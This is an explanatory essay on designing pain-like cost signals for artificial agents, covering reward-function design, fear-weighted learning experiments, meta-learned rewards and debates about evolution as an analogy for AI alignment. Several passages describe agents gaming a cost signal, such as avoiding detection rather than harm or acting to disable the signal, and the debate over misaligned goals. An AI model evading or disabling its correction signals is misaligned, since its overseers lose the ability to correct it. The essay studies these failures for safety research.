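The proposal is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge obstacles. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so it would need millions of simulated lives. The researchers expect that agents relying on proxy signals might develop their own versions of addiction and self-harm when the signals no longer suit the environment. They also note that if such signals work much as pain or fear do in animals, whether the agents have moral status becomes an open question.

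Neither design tracks pain and pleasure separately. LeCun's cost module adds everything into one number, and the forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* quotes him describing a cost as "a negative reward".

### What should set the signal off

Byrnes thinks the hard part is deciding what the signal should respond to. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls LeCun's analysis of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", though he credits him for having a proposal at all. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and that the rest will be about how to maximise it.

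His simplest example is a penalty for lying. The penalty can apply only when someone detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. A pain-like signal has the same weakness, because it penalises only the damage the agent's sensors register. An agent could reduce the penalty by avoiding damage or by getting damaged where it has no sensors.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates a version of this problem in animals. Suppose evolution has made the sight of a large spider unpleasant. A spider that has crawled out of view is just as dangerous, but genes cannot build a detector for "there is a spider somewhere behind me". A cost predictor may at first treat the hidden spider as bad because it resembles the visible one. But the unpleasantness stops whenever the animal looks away, so the predictor soon learns to treat looking away as a solution.

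Byrnes's answer is to put some of the learning before the cost signal instead of after it. A trained detector learns what tends to accompany visible spiders. When the animal only believes a spider is near, the detector triggers the real cost signal, so the predictor does not unlearn its fear. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes a similar mechanism for compassion. He hypothesizes that people have a detector for other people that learns only when someone is physically present. At other times it still responds but doesn't update, so it never learns to stop responding to absent friends.

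This is an attractive way to handle hidden dangers, but it makes false alarms harder to get rid of. If the detector triggers a real cost when it detects something that only resembles a spider, and updates only when an inborn detector confirms a spider, harmless encounters will not correct the error. Byrnes accepts that a drive of this kind will make mistakes in both directions. His examples for compassion are concern for teddy bears and indifference to the suffering of slaves.

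Byrnes also describes a dilemma over how long an agent should keep learning from the signal. The more closely the agent's wants match the signal, the more it will exploit the signal's errors. If the learning stops early, the agent's wants will depend partly on which experiences it happened to have first. He says he has no elegant resolution.

Another of Branwen's examples complicates his argument. Many people refuse an addictive drug they would enjoy because they don't want to become addicted, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effect. In both cases the person acts on a forecast rather than on the reward signal, and the person taking naltrexone also changes the signal. This is admirable in a recovering addict, but an engineer relying on a pain signal to correct an agent's plans would not want the agent to do the same. The signal can correct a plan only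 after the agent has begun to carry it out, which is too late if the plan is to disable the signal.

Byrnes focuses mainly on compassion and the wish for approval, and he was still working on human social drives as a starting point for AI in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) also want to design agents on the principles of animal feeling, and propose starting with a model of a roundworm. These proposals are arguments and hypotheses about what to build, and none includes an experiment showing that an agent with such a signal behaves better.

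### Whether a cost is more than a low reward

A sceptic might say that a pain signal is just a reward with a minus sign, which agents already have. Suppose an agent always acts for exactly ten steps. One route gives it a total of −3 and another gives it −7. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes the totals to 17 and 13. All the rewards may now be positive, but the first route is still better by 4. In general, over a fixed number of steps $T$,

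$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT$$

The agent receives the extra $cT$ whatever it does, so the best policy does not change. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot that yelled for help when injured would still yell after such a change, so it would be odd to conclude that its pain had gone.

Adding a constant to each step's reward matters if the agent can affect how long the task lasts. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit, it loses 5 points on a 5-step path and 20 on a 20-step path, so it should hurry. If we add 2 points to every step, it earns 5 on the short path and 20 on the long one, so it should delay reaching the exit. The constant can also affect learning, even when the number of steps is fixed. If an agent's value estimates all start at zero and it receives only penalties, anything it has tried looks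 worse than anything it hasn't, which encourages it to explore. With only positive rewards, it may settle for the first thing it tries.

Rewarding an agent for getting away from harm is a different and worse change, because an agent rewarded each time it returned to safety would have a reason to seek out danger.

The stronger case for a separate signal concerns what the agent remembers and how the memory affects its actions, since a negative sign alone does not make pain special. Suppose a place offers food worth 10 and a shock worth −4. An agent with one estimate learns that the place is worth 6, the same as a harmless place with food worth 6. An agent with two estimates remembers the 10 and the −4 separately. If damage to its body makes another shock three times as harmful, it can immediately work out that the place is now worth −2. The agent with one estimate has to go back and be shocked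 again to learn this.

In 2017, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour built this separation into MaxPain, an algorithm that learns about rewards and punishments in parallel and combines what it has learned to choose an action. Seymour later worked on a version in which the influence of punishment changes with experience.

### A fear that fades as the world becomes predictable

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, combined two learning systems. The ordinary one, which they call instrumental, learns how good each action is, counting rewards and punishments together. The other, which they call Pavlovian after the studies of conditioning in dogs, learns only how much punishment to expect in each situation, and pushes the agent to withdraw. The tendency to take an action $a$ is roughly

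$$(1-\omega)\,A(a) + \omega\,P(a)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the ordinary system's estimate of how much better than usual the action will be. $P(a)$ is the expected punishment if the action is a withdrawal, and zero otherwise. The weight $\omega$ runs from 0 (no fear) to 1 (only fear).

Suppose $A$ is 0.2 for approaching and −0.2 for withdrawing, and the expected punishment is 0.5. When $\omega$ is 0.1, approaching scores 0.18 and withdrawing scores −0.13, so the agent will usually approach. When $\omega$ is 0.5, approaching scores 0.10 and withdrawing scores 0.15, so it will usually withdraw.

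In the flexible version, $\omega$ depends on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, multiplies it by a constant, and uses the result, capped at 1, as $\omega$. Fear's influence therefore shrinks as outcomes become more predictable.

The researchers first tested the agents in grid worlds. An agent started in one corner and had to reach a goal with a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, while squares along the way each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went astray. Over 1,000 attempts, they added up each agent's pain to measure safety and its steps to measure efficiency.

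With $\omega$ fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than with no fear, but needed more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it wandered for a long time without finding the goal and kept slipping onto painful squares. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its $\omega$ eventually stopped falling at 0.42, because the stray moves never became predictable.

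Two other mazes show how a fixed level of fear can affect learning. In one, a larger reward lay beyond a painful patch and a smaller one was safe to reach. The larger reward was slightly better even after accounting for the pain and delay, and the fearless agent chose the two about equally often. The more fearful the agent, the less it learned about the squares leading to the larger reward. The other maze had three routes with different amounts of pain. There, more fear reduced pain up to an $\omega$ of about 0.7, above which pain and the number of steps could both rise.

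When the researchers moved the goal halfway through the 1,000 attempts, the flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while an agent with $\omega$ fixed at 0.5 stayed rigid. In another simulation, meant to resemble chronic pain, staying still was painful but moving could bring relief. Agents with constant fear tended to get stuck, but the flexible agent got out. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the problem in anxiety and chronic pain may be a failure to reduce fear when the world becomes predictable, rather than simply too much fear. If so, treatment might focus on helping patients tell what they can control from what they can't.

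The researchers tuned the flexible scheme separately for each grid world, and in the main comparison tested it against only three fixed weights. They claim only that some setting of the scheme eases the conflict between safety and efficiency. Evolution would have to do the tuning in an animal, and an outer loop could do it in an artificial agent.

The agents were also given a set of withdrawal moves at the start, learned by a version of the agent that had trained in the same grid with punishments and no rewards. One of the referees whose reports accompany the preprint of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* objected that this training would expose a real agent to a great deal of danger before it was safe. The researchers replied that the training stands in for evolution, and that learning the withdrawal moves during the experiment gave similar results. But the estimates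 of punishment still began at zero, so the fear system could not protect an agent from the first harm of a new kind.

### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To look for the same flexibility in people, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 volunteers respond to jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, the participant either reached out to touch the jellyfish or pulled a hand back, and then sometimes got a painful electric shock. For one colour, touching led to a shock 20% of the time and pulling back led to one 80% of the time. For another colour, the odds were reversed. The last two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the participant did, until halfway through the experiment, when the participant's choice began to affect those shocks too.

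If fear follows uncertainty, people should have pulled back too readily in the first half and less so in the second. Participants learned the task. They received an average of 89 shocks, compared with the 120 that guessing would have produced. The researchers then scored four models on how well they predicted the participants' choices, with and without reaction times. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
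|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant bias towards touching or withdrawing | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With that bias and a fixed fear weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With that bias and a flexible fear weight | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The flexible model did best both times. A fixed fear weight improved the scores very little, and making the weight flexible improved them by another 84 and 91 points. The largest improvement came from the constant bias, which reflects most participants' inclination to touch the jellyfish and has nothing to do with learned fear.

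Direct measures of behaviour did not confirm the effect. The tendency to withdraw too often in the first half fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0504), as did the corresponding effect in reaction times (p = 0.09). The evidence was weaker still for the crucial prediction that the tendency would decrease as the jellyfish became controllable (p = 0.76 for choices and 0.15 for reaction times). Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noisy measures, which cannot be used to distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

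Another problem is that uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a model with a declining fear weight could fit well simply because people changed with practice or got used to the shocks. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable. For now, the human data are compatible with a flexible fear system but are not strong evidence for one.

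### Would a larger penalty do as well?

The journal's editors called the case for the flexible combination convincing, but one referee doubted that the simulations showed any advantage in having a second system. The referee argued that an ordinary learner with a larger penalty for pain, which Mahajan and colleagues had not tested, would probably do the same. They conceded in the published paper that greater sensitivity to punishment might produce similar behaviour, and said they were not arguing that a separate fear system is necessary. They suggested that the fear system may be how the brain implements sensitivity to punishment.

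The missing comparison matters to engineers because increasing a penalty takes a one-line change, while a second learning system needs its own estimates and a rule for weighting them. A fair test would give an ordinary learner the best penalty for each grid world, perhaps one that shrinks as outcomes become predictable, and check whether the flexible agent still performed better.

Mahajan and colleagues still see an advantage in the separate system because a large reward cannot erase its memory of punishment. The memory does survive, but a large reward can still outweigh it. In the example with $\omega$ at 0.5 and an expected punishment of 0.5, the agent leans towards approaching when the ordinary system's value for approaching is more than 0.5 above its value for withdrawing. The referee put the same objection more strongly, writing that the scheme "does not seem to be 'safe' in any strict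 sense", because a large enough promised reward would lead the agent to its death. The researchers replied that the protection holds only up to a point.

The referee suggested instead that the agent drop any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the reward. That would be safer against a single catastrophe, provided the agent can predict it. But an agent that is never allowed to approach anything it predicts to be very harmful can't discover when such a prediction is wrong, so a strict limit could make the avoidance trap permanent.

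## The view that the comparison with evolution settles little

The four views above all treat animals as a guide to how artificial agents will behave or how people should build them. Steven Byrnes, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who write about AI safety, have each argued that evolution is a poor guide. They were replying to broad claims about advanced AI, such as the argument that evolution gives reason to expect misaligned goals, and not to claims about pain. Their objections still apply to meta-learned cost signals, though some of the objections support the comparison.

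### Who designs the signal

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come about the way the human brain did. In that case, people would run an automated search, the search would do most of the design work, and the resulting system would then think and learn without further help from the search. Byrnes thinks two of these three things could easily be true together, but probably not all three.

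Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained agent. The engineers then take the role of evolution. He expects them to write the learning algorithm themselves and add their own reward function, "starting with whatever is easy and obvious", then adjust it by trial and error. People built flying machines in the same way, studying birds and designing the aircraft themselves rather than evolving them over generations.

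Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design. An image classifier is a good example because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run and rests on fairly simple principles. A search for learning algorithms could also take weeks or months to produce each result, and each result would provide very little information.

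Picking the best of 1,000 candidates provides at most about 10 bits of information, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. If each trial lifetime takes a month, ten years allow 120 rounds of selection, which provide at most 1,200 bits. That is enough to set a few dozen numbers precisely, but far too few to specify a large neural network.

One commenter objected that an automated search in 2021 had reinvented temporal-difference learning, the method behind the earlier formula for a cost predictor. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of information, and that its designers had made sure the method was among the options. The rest of the agent was probably thousands of lines of code written by people.

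Part of Byrnes's case is now out of date. He wrote that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) have since used an outer loop to find a learning rule that outperforms many hand-designed ones. The rule is a neural network, initially random, that determines how agents update their predictions and policies. The researchers ran a large population of agents in different games and calculated which way to adjust each number in the network so that the agents would do better. This calculation provides far more information than a ranking of candidates. The finished rule also worked in games that the researchers had not used to find it.

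Other results are less encouraging for automated search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that learned algorithms often transfer poorly to new tasks. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes a small-budget attempt to find a rule using sixteen randomly generated environments instead of human-designed games. DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, outscored the learned rule on most games of both kinds. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes new difficulties for learned rules when other agents are also learning.

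The agents in the DeepMind experiment still got their rewards from the games. The outer loop learned how agents should learn, while people decided what counted as good or bad. This is the opposite of meta-learning a cost signal. Byrnes may have been wrong that people would write the learning algorithm but right that they would write the reward.

His argument therefore limits how often the comparison applies, but doesn't refute it. An outer search sets the signal in the thirst experiment and in *Habitats*, which evolves reward programs. The information limit is less of a problem for cost signals than for whole learning algorithms. Choosing among the 3,240 reward functions in the thirst experiment took fewer than 12 bits, and that was enough to produce a penalty on thirst. If an engineer writes the cost function by hand, the part of the comparison about the outer loop no longer applies, but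 the rest does. The robot hand, for example, fell into the avoidance trap with a penalty that people had written.

### Shaping learners and shaping what they learn

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while the methods that kept them aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to the sudden rise of human civilisation, which Pope attributes to culture. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Nearly everything an animal learned used to be lost when it died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genes did.

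Pope's underlying point is that evolution shaped learners, whereas ordinary AI training directly shapes what the system learns. He applies this to mismatch as well. An office worker has learned in modern surroundings all her life, so Pope rejects the common view of modern humans as a trained system that has met unfamiliar inputs. He sees her and her distant ancestor on the savannah as two "training runs" of much the same system on different data. The differences between them are therefore little evidence of how one trained AI would behave in a new setting.

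This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence about a language model that a company trains once and then releases. But Pope's description fits a meta-learned cost signal almost perfectly, because an outer loop shapes the signal in one environment and a new agent then learns from it in another. This is why each new agent would learn to avoid the harmless pipe.

Pope lists three things a developer would have to do to repeat what happened in human evolution:

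- create an inner learner whose own objective doesn't mention human values
- give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer process
- let it run without any supervision from the outer process

He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. He acknowledges that researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but thinks a very uneven split of computing power between them would be wasteful. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer loop. Later work removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

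A meta-learned cost signal can easily meet the condition about objectives, because $r$ need not mention $F$. The imbalance is also large in some current systems, at least when counted in steps, a crude measure of optimisation power. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of reinforcement learning algorithms, sometimes including how an agent processes its rewards. In the final round, each candidate program's score was an average over three training runs of a million steps each. Those three million steps are about a four-hundredth of Pope's figure for a human generation. The developer decides whether to leave the agent unsupervised.

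Pope calls the gap between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted result of evolution's two-level process. His argument is therefore a reason to avoid building such a process without a clear benefit, and to take evolution's failures seriously when building one.

### Learning from reward within a lifetime

Evolution built the brain's reward circuitry, and people develop values as they learn from its signals. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner thinks the way this learning produces values is far more informative about AI than the way evolution led to them. Brains and artificial agents both learn through many small updates, partly from rewards and partly by predicting what they will sense. Human learning has also produced values billions of times, once in each person. Turner concedes that brains differ from AI systems, but argues that evolution differs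 from AI training in nearly all the same ways and to a greater degree.

He also warns against treating a reward as a statement of what the learner should want. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat is useful because it changes what the dog does next. The penalty on thirst was useful for the same reason.

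If Turner is right, the most useful animal evidence for engineers is about learning within a lifetime, such as the dogs that kept jumping over a barrier and the rats that learned to fear a tone. The extinctions on islands would matter less.

But his comparison starts with the reward circuitry already in place. When a cost signal is meta-learned, we also want to know what signal the outer loop will produce. Billions of people don't provide billions of independent tests of that, because they share nearly the same circuitry. Comparisons between species, such as the one between omnivores and vampire bats, are more useful.

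Evidence from humans has another weakness, even as evidence about learning within a lifetime. One reader objected that people acquire most of their values through language and social life, and that innate drives play only a part. The same could be true of some aversions. A man who refuses recycled water may be responding to what his neighbours say about it as well as to an evolved sense of contagion. Experiments with rats largely avoid this problem.

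### Inspecting, testing and revising a cost

Unlike evolution, engineers can test a cost function on a thousand chosen situations and see what number it assigns to each. If it penalises harmless pipes, they can change it and test it again the same week. They also don't have to encode it in a genome. Byrnes points out that the human genome is under a gigabyte, and that only a fraction of it could encode knowledge. Engineers can give an agent a much larger cost function, or a detector trained on a million labelled photographs of spiders.

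Li and colleagues show how useful inspection can be. Their search improved a simulated four-legged robot's score by only 1.4%, which could have meant that the task was hard or the search had gone badly. When they read the winning program, they found that three components were unchanged and that it lacked an improvement found in nearly all their other winning programs. They started again from a stronger program and improved on it by 27.3%. Evolution has no equivalent of reading the code and starting again. But reading is much harder when the signal is a neural network.

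Revision can be quick too. Li and colleagues estimate that testing 230 candidate programs in full would take about 1,330 hours on one graphics processor. They cut this to about 87 hours, or less than four days, by discarding weak candidates early. An agent whose useful life lasts months would take much longer to test.

Test scores can mislead, though. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it, the evolved program's average score was 141 times the original program's. The evolved program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so two of them fell below the original's average of 6.8. Someone who saw only the averages might think the evolved program was reliably better.

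Inspection also depends on recognising a failure. Suppose a cost function misses the danger in one situation in 1,000. If engineers test it on 500 situations chosen at random, they have a 61% chance of seeing no misses. With 3,000 situations, the chance falls to 5%. But these figures assume that the tests include the kind of situation where the function fails, and that somebody knows the right answer. More tests of hisses will not reveal the silent hazard in the earlier example if nobody has thought of it.

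### The case for learning from animals

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disagrees with the sceptics and thinks AI researchers should study how evolution got brains to serve genes. Genes are slow and simple compared with the brains they build, yet most animals spend their lives doing things that helped their ancestors reproduce. People may similarly be slow and simple compared with future AI.

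According to Miller, evolution gave animals many specialised motives and no general desire for fitness. He doubts that limited brainpower explains this. In his view, a single fitness-seeking system would get feedback too poor to learn from, as it would if it counted descendants. It would also be fragile, and other animals could manipulate it. The animal might also find ways to satisfy the system without reproducing. Miller therefore suggests splitting AI alignment into separate problems. For example, preventing cyberattacks might call for something like an immune system, while a robot that looks after children might need motives like those of animals that care for others' young.

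Miller does not think evolution makes alignment look easy. We see the species that survived, and he estimates that quadrillions of animals failed along the way. Byrnes replied that these failures don't show how hard the problem is for an engineer, because evolution solves both easy and hard problems through enormous amounts of trial and error. He also questioned how separate the motives can be. An animal torn between food and safety eventually does one thing, so something in its brain must weigh them against each other.

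Jacob Cannell goes further than Miller in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that intelligence enormously increased humans' success by evolution's measure. If intelligence usually led brains to abandon their genes' interests, he would expect to find traces of other clever species that died out. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same species a failure because people don't care about spreading their genes. Cannell is judging results so far, while Yudkowsky and Soares are judging motives. We have only one technological species to study, so we can't learn much from either argument about how often an outer loop succeeds.

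### Which inferences survive

We can sort the lessons from animals by removing every mention of genes, nerves and ancestors from the argument for each one and checking whether its conclusion still follows. If it does, the lesson depends on the structure of the problem and applies to any agent that faces that problem. Otherwise, the lesson depends on biology, and engineers need separate evidence before they apply it to a machine.

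| Inference | What it depends on | Does it apply to artificial agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms from a well-set alarm system can be false | Misses do much more harm than false alarms, and the senses are unreliable | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Avoidance can keep a false alarm alive | The learner gets evidence only about what it tries | Yes, unless it explores or gets the evidence some other way |
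| A good signal can fail in new surroundings | The signal relies on a cue whose link to harm can break | Yes, for any signal based on a proxy |
| Snakes are easier to learn to fear than flowers | The history of primates | No, though an outer loop could create other biases |
| Expecting pain can make it worse | The way the nervous system processes pain | Only if someone builds in a similar feedback |
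| Contamination seems permanent | Germs are invisible, and a trace can be enough | Not where sensors can confirm that the danger has gone |
| A bad signal takes generations to correct | Inheritance through genes | No |

Even where the inference applies, researchers would need new evidence to estimate the numbers. Nobody can use the rate of panic attacks in people to predict how often a robot will retreat for no reason. A sceptic could correctly add that the inferences in the top three rows don't depend on evidence from animals, since the formula for an alarm's threshold works equally well for a smoke detector. Those inferences would therefore hold even if every objection to the evolutionary analogy were correct.

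Miller's advice to use many specialised signals is harder to classify. It rests on biology if animals have separate motives because mutations alter brains piecemeal, but it applies to machines too if a single signal is easier for others to manipulate or for the agent to cheat. Engineers could test this by training some agents with one combined signal and similar agents with several separate ones, then giving both groups the same opportunities to cheat.

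## What an outer loop selects when it learns a cost signal

An outer loop ranks candidate cost signals by the scores of the agents that learn from them, without checking whether a signal responds to harm. Agents that get hurt tend to score badly, so people who find the comparison with pain useful expect the winning signal to respond to harm. But a signal could also win because it helped agents in the training environments in some other way, and it might then give no warning of a harm that training left out.

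### Harms too rare to select against

Suppose a harm occurs once in a million episodes, and the outer loop judges each candidate signal on 10,000 episodes. The chance that a candidate meets the harm at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, each candidate would need about 3 million episodes.

For the other 99% of candidates, the score contains no information about the harm, and it can even rank the wrong signal higher. Suppose an agent loses 100,000 points when the harm occurs. A protective signal prevents the harm but makes agents miss opportunities worth 0.01 points per episode. Unprotected agents lose an average of 0.1 points per episode to the harm, ten times what protected agents lose in missed opportunities.

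In a population of 1,000 candidates, suppose half are protective. Over 10,000 episodes, every protective candidate loses 100 points. About 5 of the 500 unprotective candidates encounter the harm and lose 100,000 points each, while the other 495 lose nothing. If the candidates are otherwise equal and the top 10% become the parents of the next generation, none of the parents will be protective.

An outer loop that compared group averages would correctly favor protective candidates, since the average unprotective candidate loses about 1,000 points. Ranking individuals discards that information. Natural selection has an advantage because it reflects deaths across enormous numbers of animals and generations. Even so, it is more likely to have produced a fear of cliffs, which must have killed many animals, than a fear of something that kills one animal in ten million.

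Engineers can make the harm more common in training. If it occurs in one episode in 100, each candidate will encounter it about 100 times. They should then count each loss at only a ten-thousandth of its true size, or the outer loop will select signals that are far too cautious. But this works only for harms that they have thought of.

### Shielding

Even a common harm can fail to shape the cost signal if agents are born avoiding it. David Ackley and Michael Littman found this in an early-1990s simulation, which *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes in some detail.

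The agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the agent's situation was, and it stayed the same for life. The action network chose the agent's moves, and its weights changed with experience. When a move led to a situation with a higher rating, the agent became more likely to move that way again. The evaluation network therefore served as a meta-learned signal for both good and bad situations.

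In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents that ate enough could reproduce, and agents that starved or got caught died. The researchers did not write a separate fitness function. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before extinction, followed closely by those that only learned. Populations that only evolved died out far sooner. These results show that learning helped, but they are weak evidence that evolution had produced good goals, since learners did nearly as well without any evolution.

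Early in a run, the genes that set how agents rated being near food varied little across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Agents still had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluation network that rated it highly. Later, agents were born approaching food, and the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn becomes inborn over many generations.

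Under the same process, the agents evolved an inborn skill at evading carnivores, but their evaluation networks became badly adapted to these predators. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues quote Ackley and Littman's explanation that the action network had apparently "shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". Selection acts on behaviour, and these agents fled from predators whatever their evaluation networks' output, so harmful mutations could build up in those networks.

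Suppose the inborn skill deals with 99 of every 100 encounters with a predator. A faulty evaluation then matters in only one of them, and selection against the fault is roughly a hundred times weaker than it would be without the skill. The population may thrive for a long time. If the predators then change their habits and the inborn skill stops working, the agents have to learn a new defence, and the faulty network may reward them for approaching the predators. Shielding therefore makes the population more likely to die out after such a change.

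Shielding requires the outer loop to set the agents' starting behaviour as well as their signal. It cannot happen in the same way if every agent starts ignorant, because a bad signal then leads to bad learning and a low score. Damoulas and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Their agents had one or two internal drives, such as energy, and each action raised a drive, lowered it or left it unchanged. An agent did well if it filled its drives and kept them full. In some runs, a genetic algorithm evolved only a reward function, and each agent had to use it to learn what to do. In others, the algorithm evolved the values of the actions directly, and the agents did not learn.

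The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so that an action that used to fill a drive now emptied it. After some early fluctuations, the runs with evolved rewards kept producing agents with perfect scores. The runs with evolved action values never stabilized, and their scores dropped suddenly even when the reversals came only once every 600 generations. The evolved rewards still worked because they applied to changes in the agent's body, and a fuller energy store is good whichever action fills it. The experiment never changed what was good for the agent, so it did not test whether the rewards would suit a new need or danger.

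A signal that nobody has tested against survival and reproduction can go wrong much faster. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) gave a simple energy-based reward to learning agents that chose whether to mate. The agents became less likely to mate until the researchers added a reward for mating itself. An outer loop that scored reward functions by the number of descendants would have quickly rejected the energy reward.

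### A penalty on something harmless

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop passed on only a learned reward function, so no inborn behaviour could shield it. One task had three objects in a small grid world. At the start of each lifetime, the computer drew a value between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for object B, and between 0 and 0.5 for object C. A might be the best or the worst object, while B was never worth visiting. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one, and it penalised visits to B throughout.

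The penalty on B seems to track harm, but in another version of the task the learned reward penalised agents for going to the better object. In that version, A was worth either 1 or −1, C was worth the opposite, and the two swapped values every 250 episodes. The penalty began a few episodes before a swap, while the better object was still worth 1. It made the agents less committed to their current habit, so they adapted faster once the values changed.

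Anyone who read that signal as a harm detector would have concluded too early that the object had turned bad. The penalty raised the agents' lifetime scores, which is all the outer loop selected for. A cost signal can raise scores by penalising harmful things, but also by unsettling a learner at the right moment. The signal isn't defective, but a high reading from a meta-learned cost signal is not always evidence that something harmful is happening.

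Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the reward function from the three-object task would work for other learners. They gave it to agents whose controls were reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down, to agents with four extra diagonal moves, and to agents that used Q-learning, a different learning algorithm from the one in meta-training. All of these agents learned successfully. Two methods that transfer a ready-made policy did poorly when the controls were reversed, and they could not be applied to the agents with extra moves or a different algorithm. With the original controls, one of those methods did better than the learned reward, since its agents could already navigate.

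These are good results for a signal that has to serve many different agents, because they show that it can work despite changes to the learner's body and learning method. But the objects stayed the same and B was always the one to avoid, so none of the tests introduced a hazard that had been missing from meta-training.

An outer loop can also produce something that looks useless until an agent has learned from it. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of neural networks instead of a cost signal. They trained each network briefly, selected those that then did best, and passed on the weights they had before training. In a pole-balancing task scored out of 1,000, the evolved networks averaged 5.3, no better than the 6.9 of untrained networks. Ordinary evolution, which selected directly for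 balancing, reached 1,000.

On another task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, the evolved networks again showed no sign of improvement over 4,000 generations. But the researchers needed only 148 rounds to train them fully, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The journal rated the evidence incomplete, and a cost signal might behave differently from a set of weights. If it does not, engineers will have to train agents on a signal to find out how good it is, because they won't be able to tell from the numbers it assigns.

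### An instinct that overrides the learner

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave the outer loop a more direct way to prevent harm. Their "instinctual" network does not assign a cost to anything. It alters the agent's movements before they happen, in each direction separately:

$$a_f = s\,a_p + (1-s)\,a_i$$

Here $a_p$ is the movement that the agent's policy outputs, $a_i$ is the movement that the instinct outputs, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the instinct also sets. If the policy outputs a movement of 0.08 to the right, the instinct outputs 0.05 to the left, and $s$ is 0.2, the agent moves 0.024 to the left. The outer loop evolves both the instinct and the policy's starting weights, but only the policy learns during the agent's life.

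The agent starts at the centre of a square and has to learn where its goal is from rewards alone. The goal can be in any of four places, and the square contains four hazards. The agent loses 10 points for every step in a hazard, and the outer loop's score includes these penalties. Each candidate had 2,000 practice steps for each goal, so a candidate that didn't avoid the hazards would have entered them many times. Unlike in the rare-harm case, the outer loop therefore had many penalties to select on.

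The table gives the average number of hazard violations during learning and a score for how close the agents got to the goals afterwards. Scores nearer to zero are better.

| Agent | Hazard violations | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy that evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
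| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary learner with neither | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct were just as safe, but they often failed to reach the goals. The instinct helped mainly by letting agents explore enough to learn while staying safe.

The two rows for separated parts are the most useful for judging what the outer loop selected. With a random policy, the instinct reduced violations by only 56% compared with the ordinary learner. It had evolved alongside a policy that was already fairly safe, so selection never tested it with an unsafe one. This resembles shielding, since each part can compensate for weaknesses in the other. An engineer who installed the instinct in a new agent and expected 0.05 violations would see far more.

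The hazards were also in the same places during evolution and testing. The instinct received both the agent's position and readings from range-finders that detect hazards, so it may have learned to recognise hazards or may have memorised where they were. Moving the hazards would be an easy way to find out.

### Sixty-four sensors in a simulated knee

In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) come closest to evolving a sense of pain. They simulated a bricklayer's knee over a working life and evolved 64 damage sensors for it. An agent then learned how hard to work. Afferent nerves carry signals from the body towards the brain.

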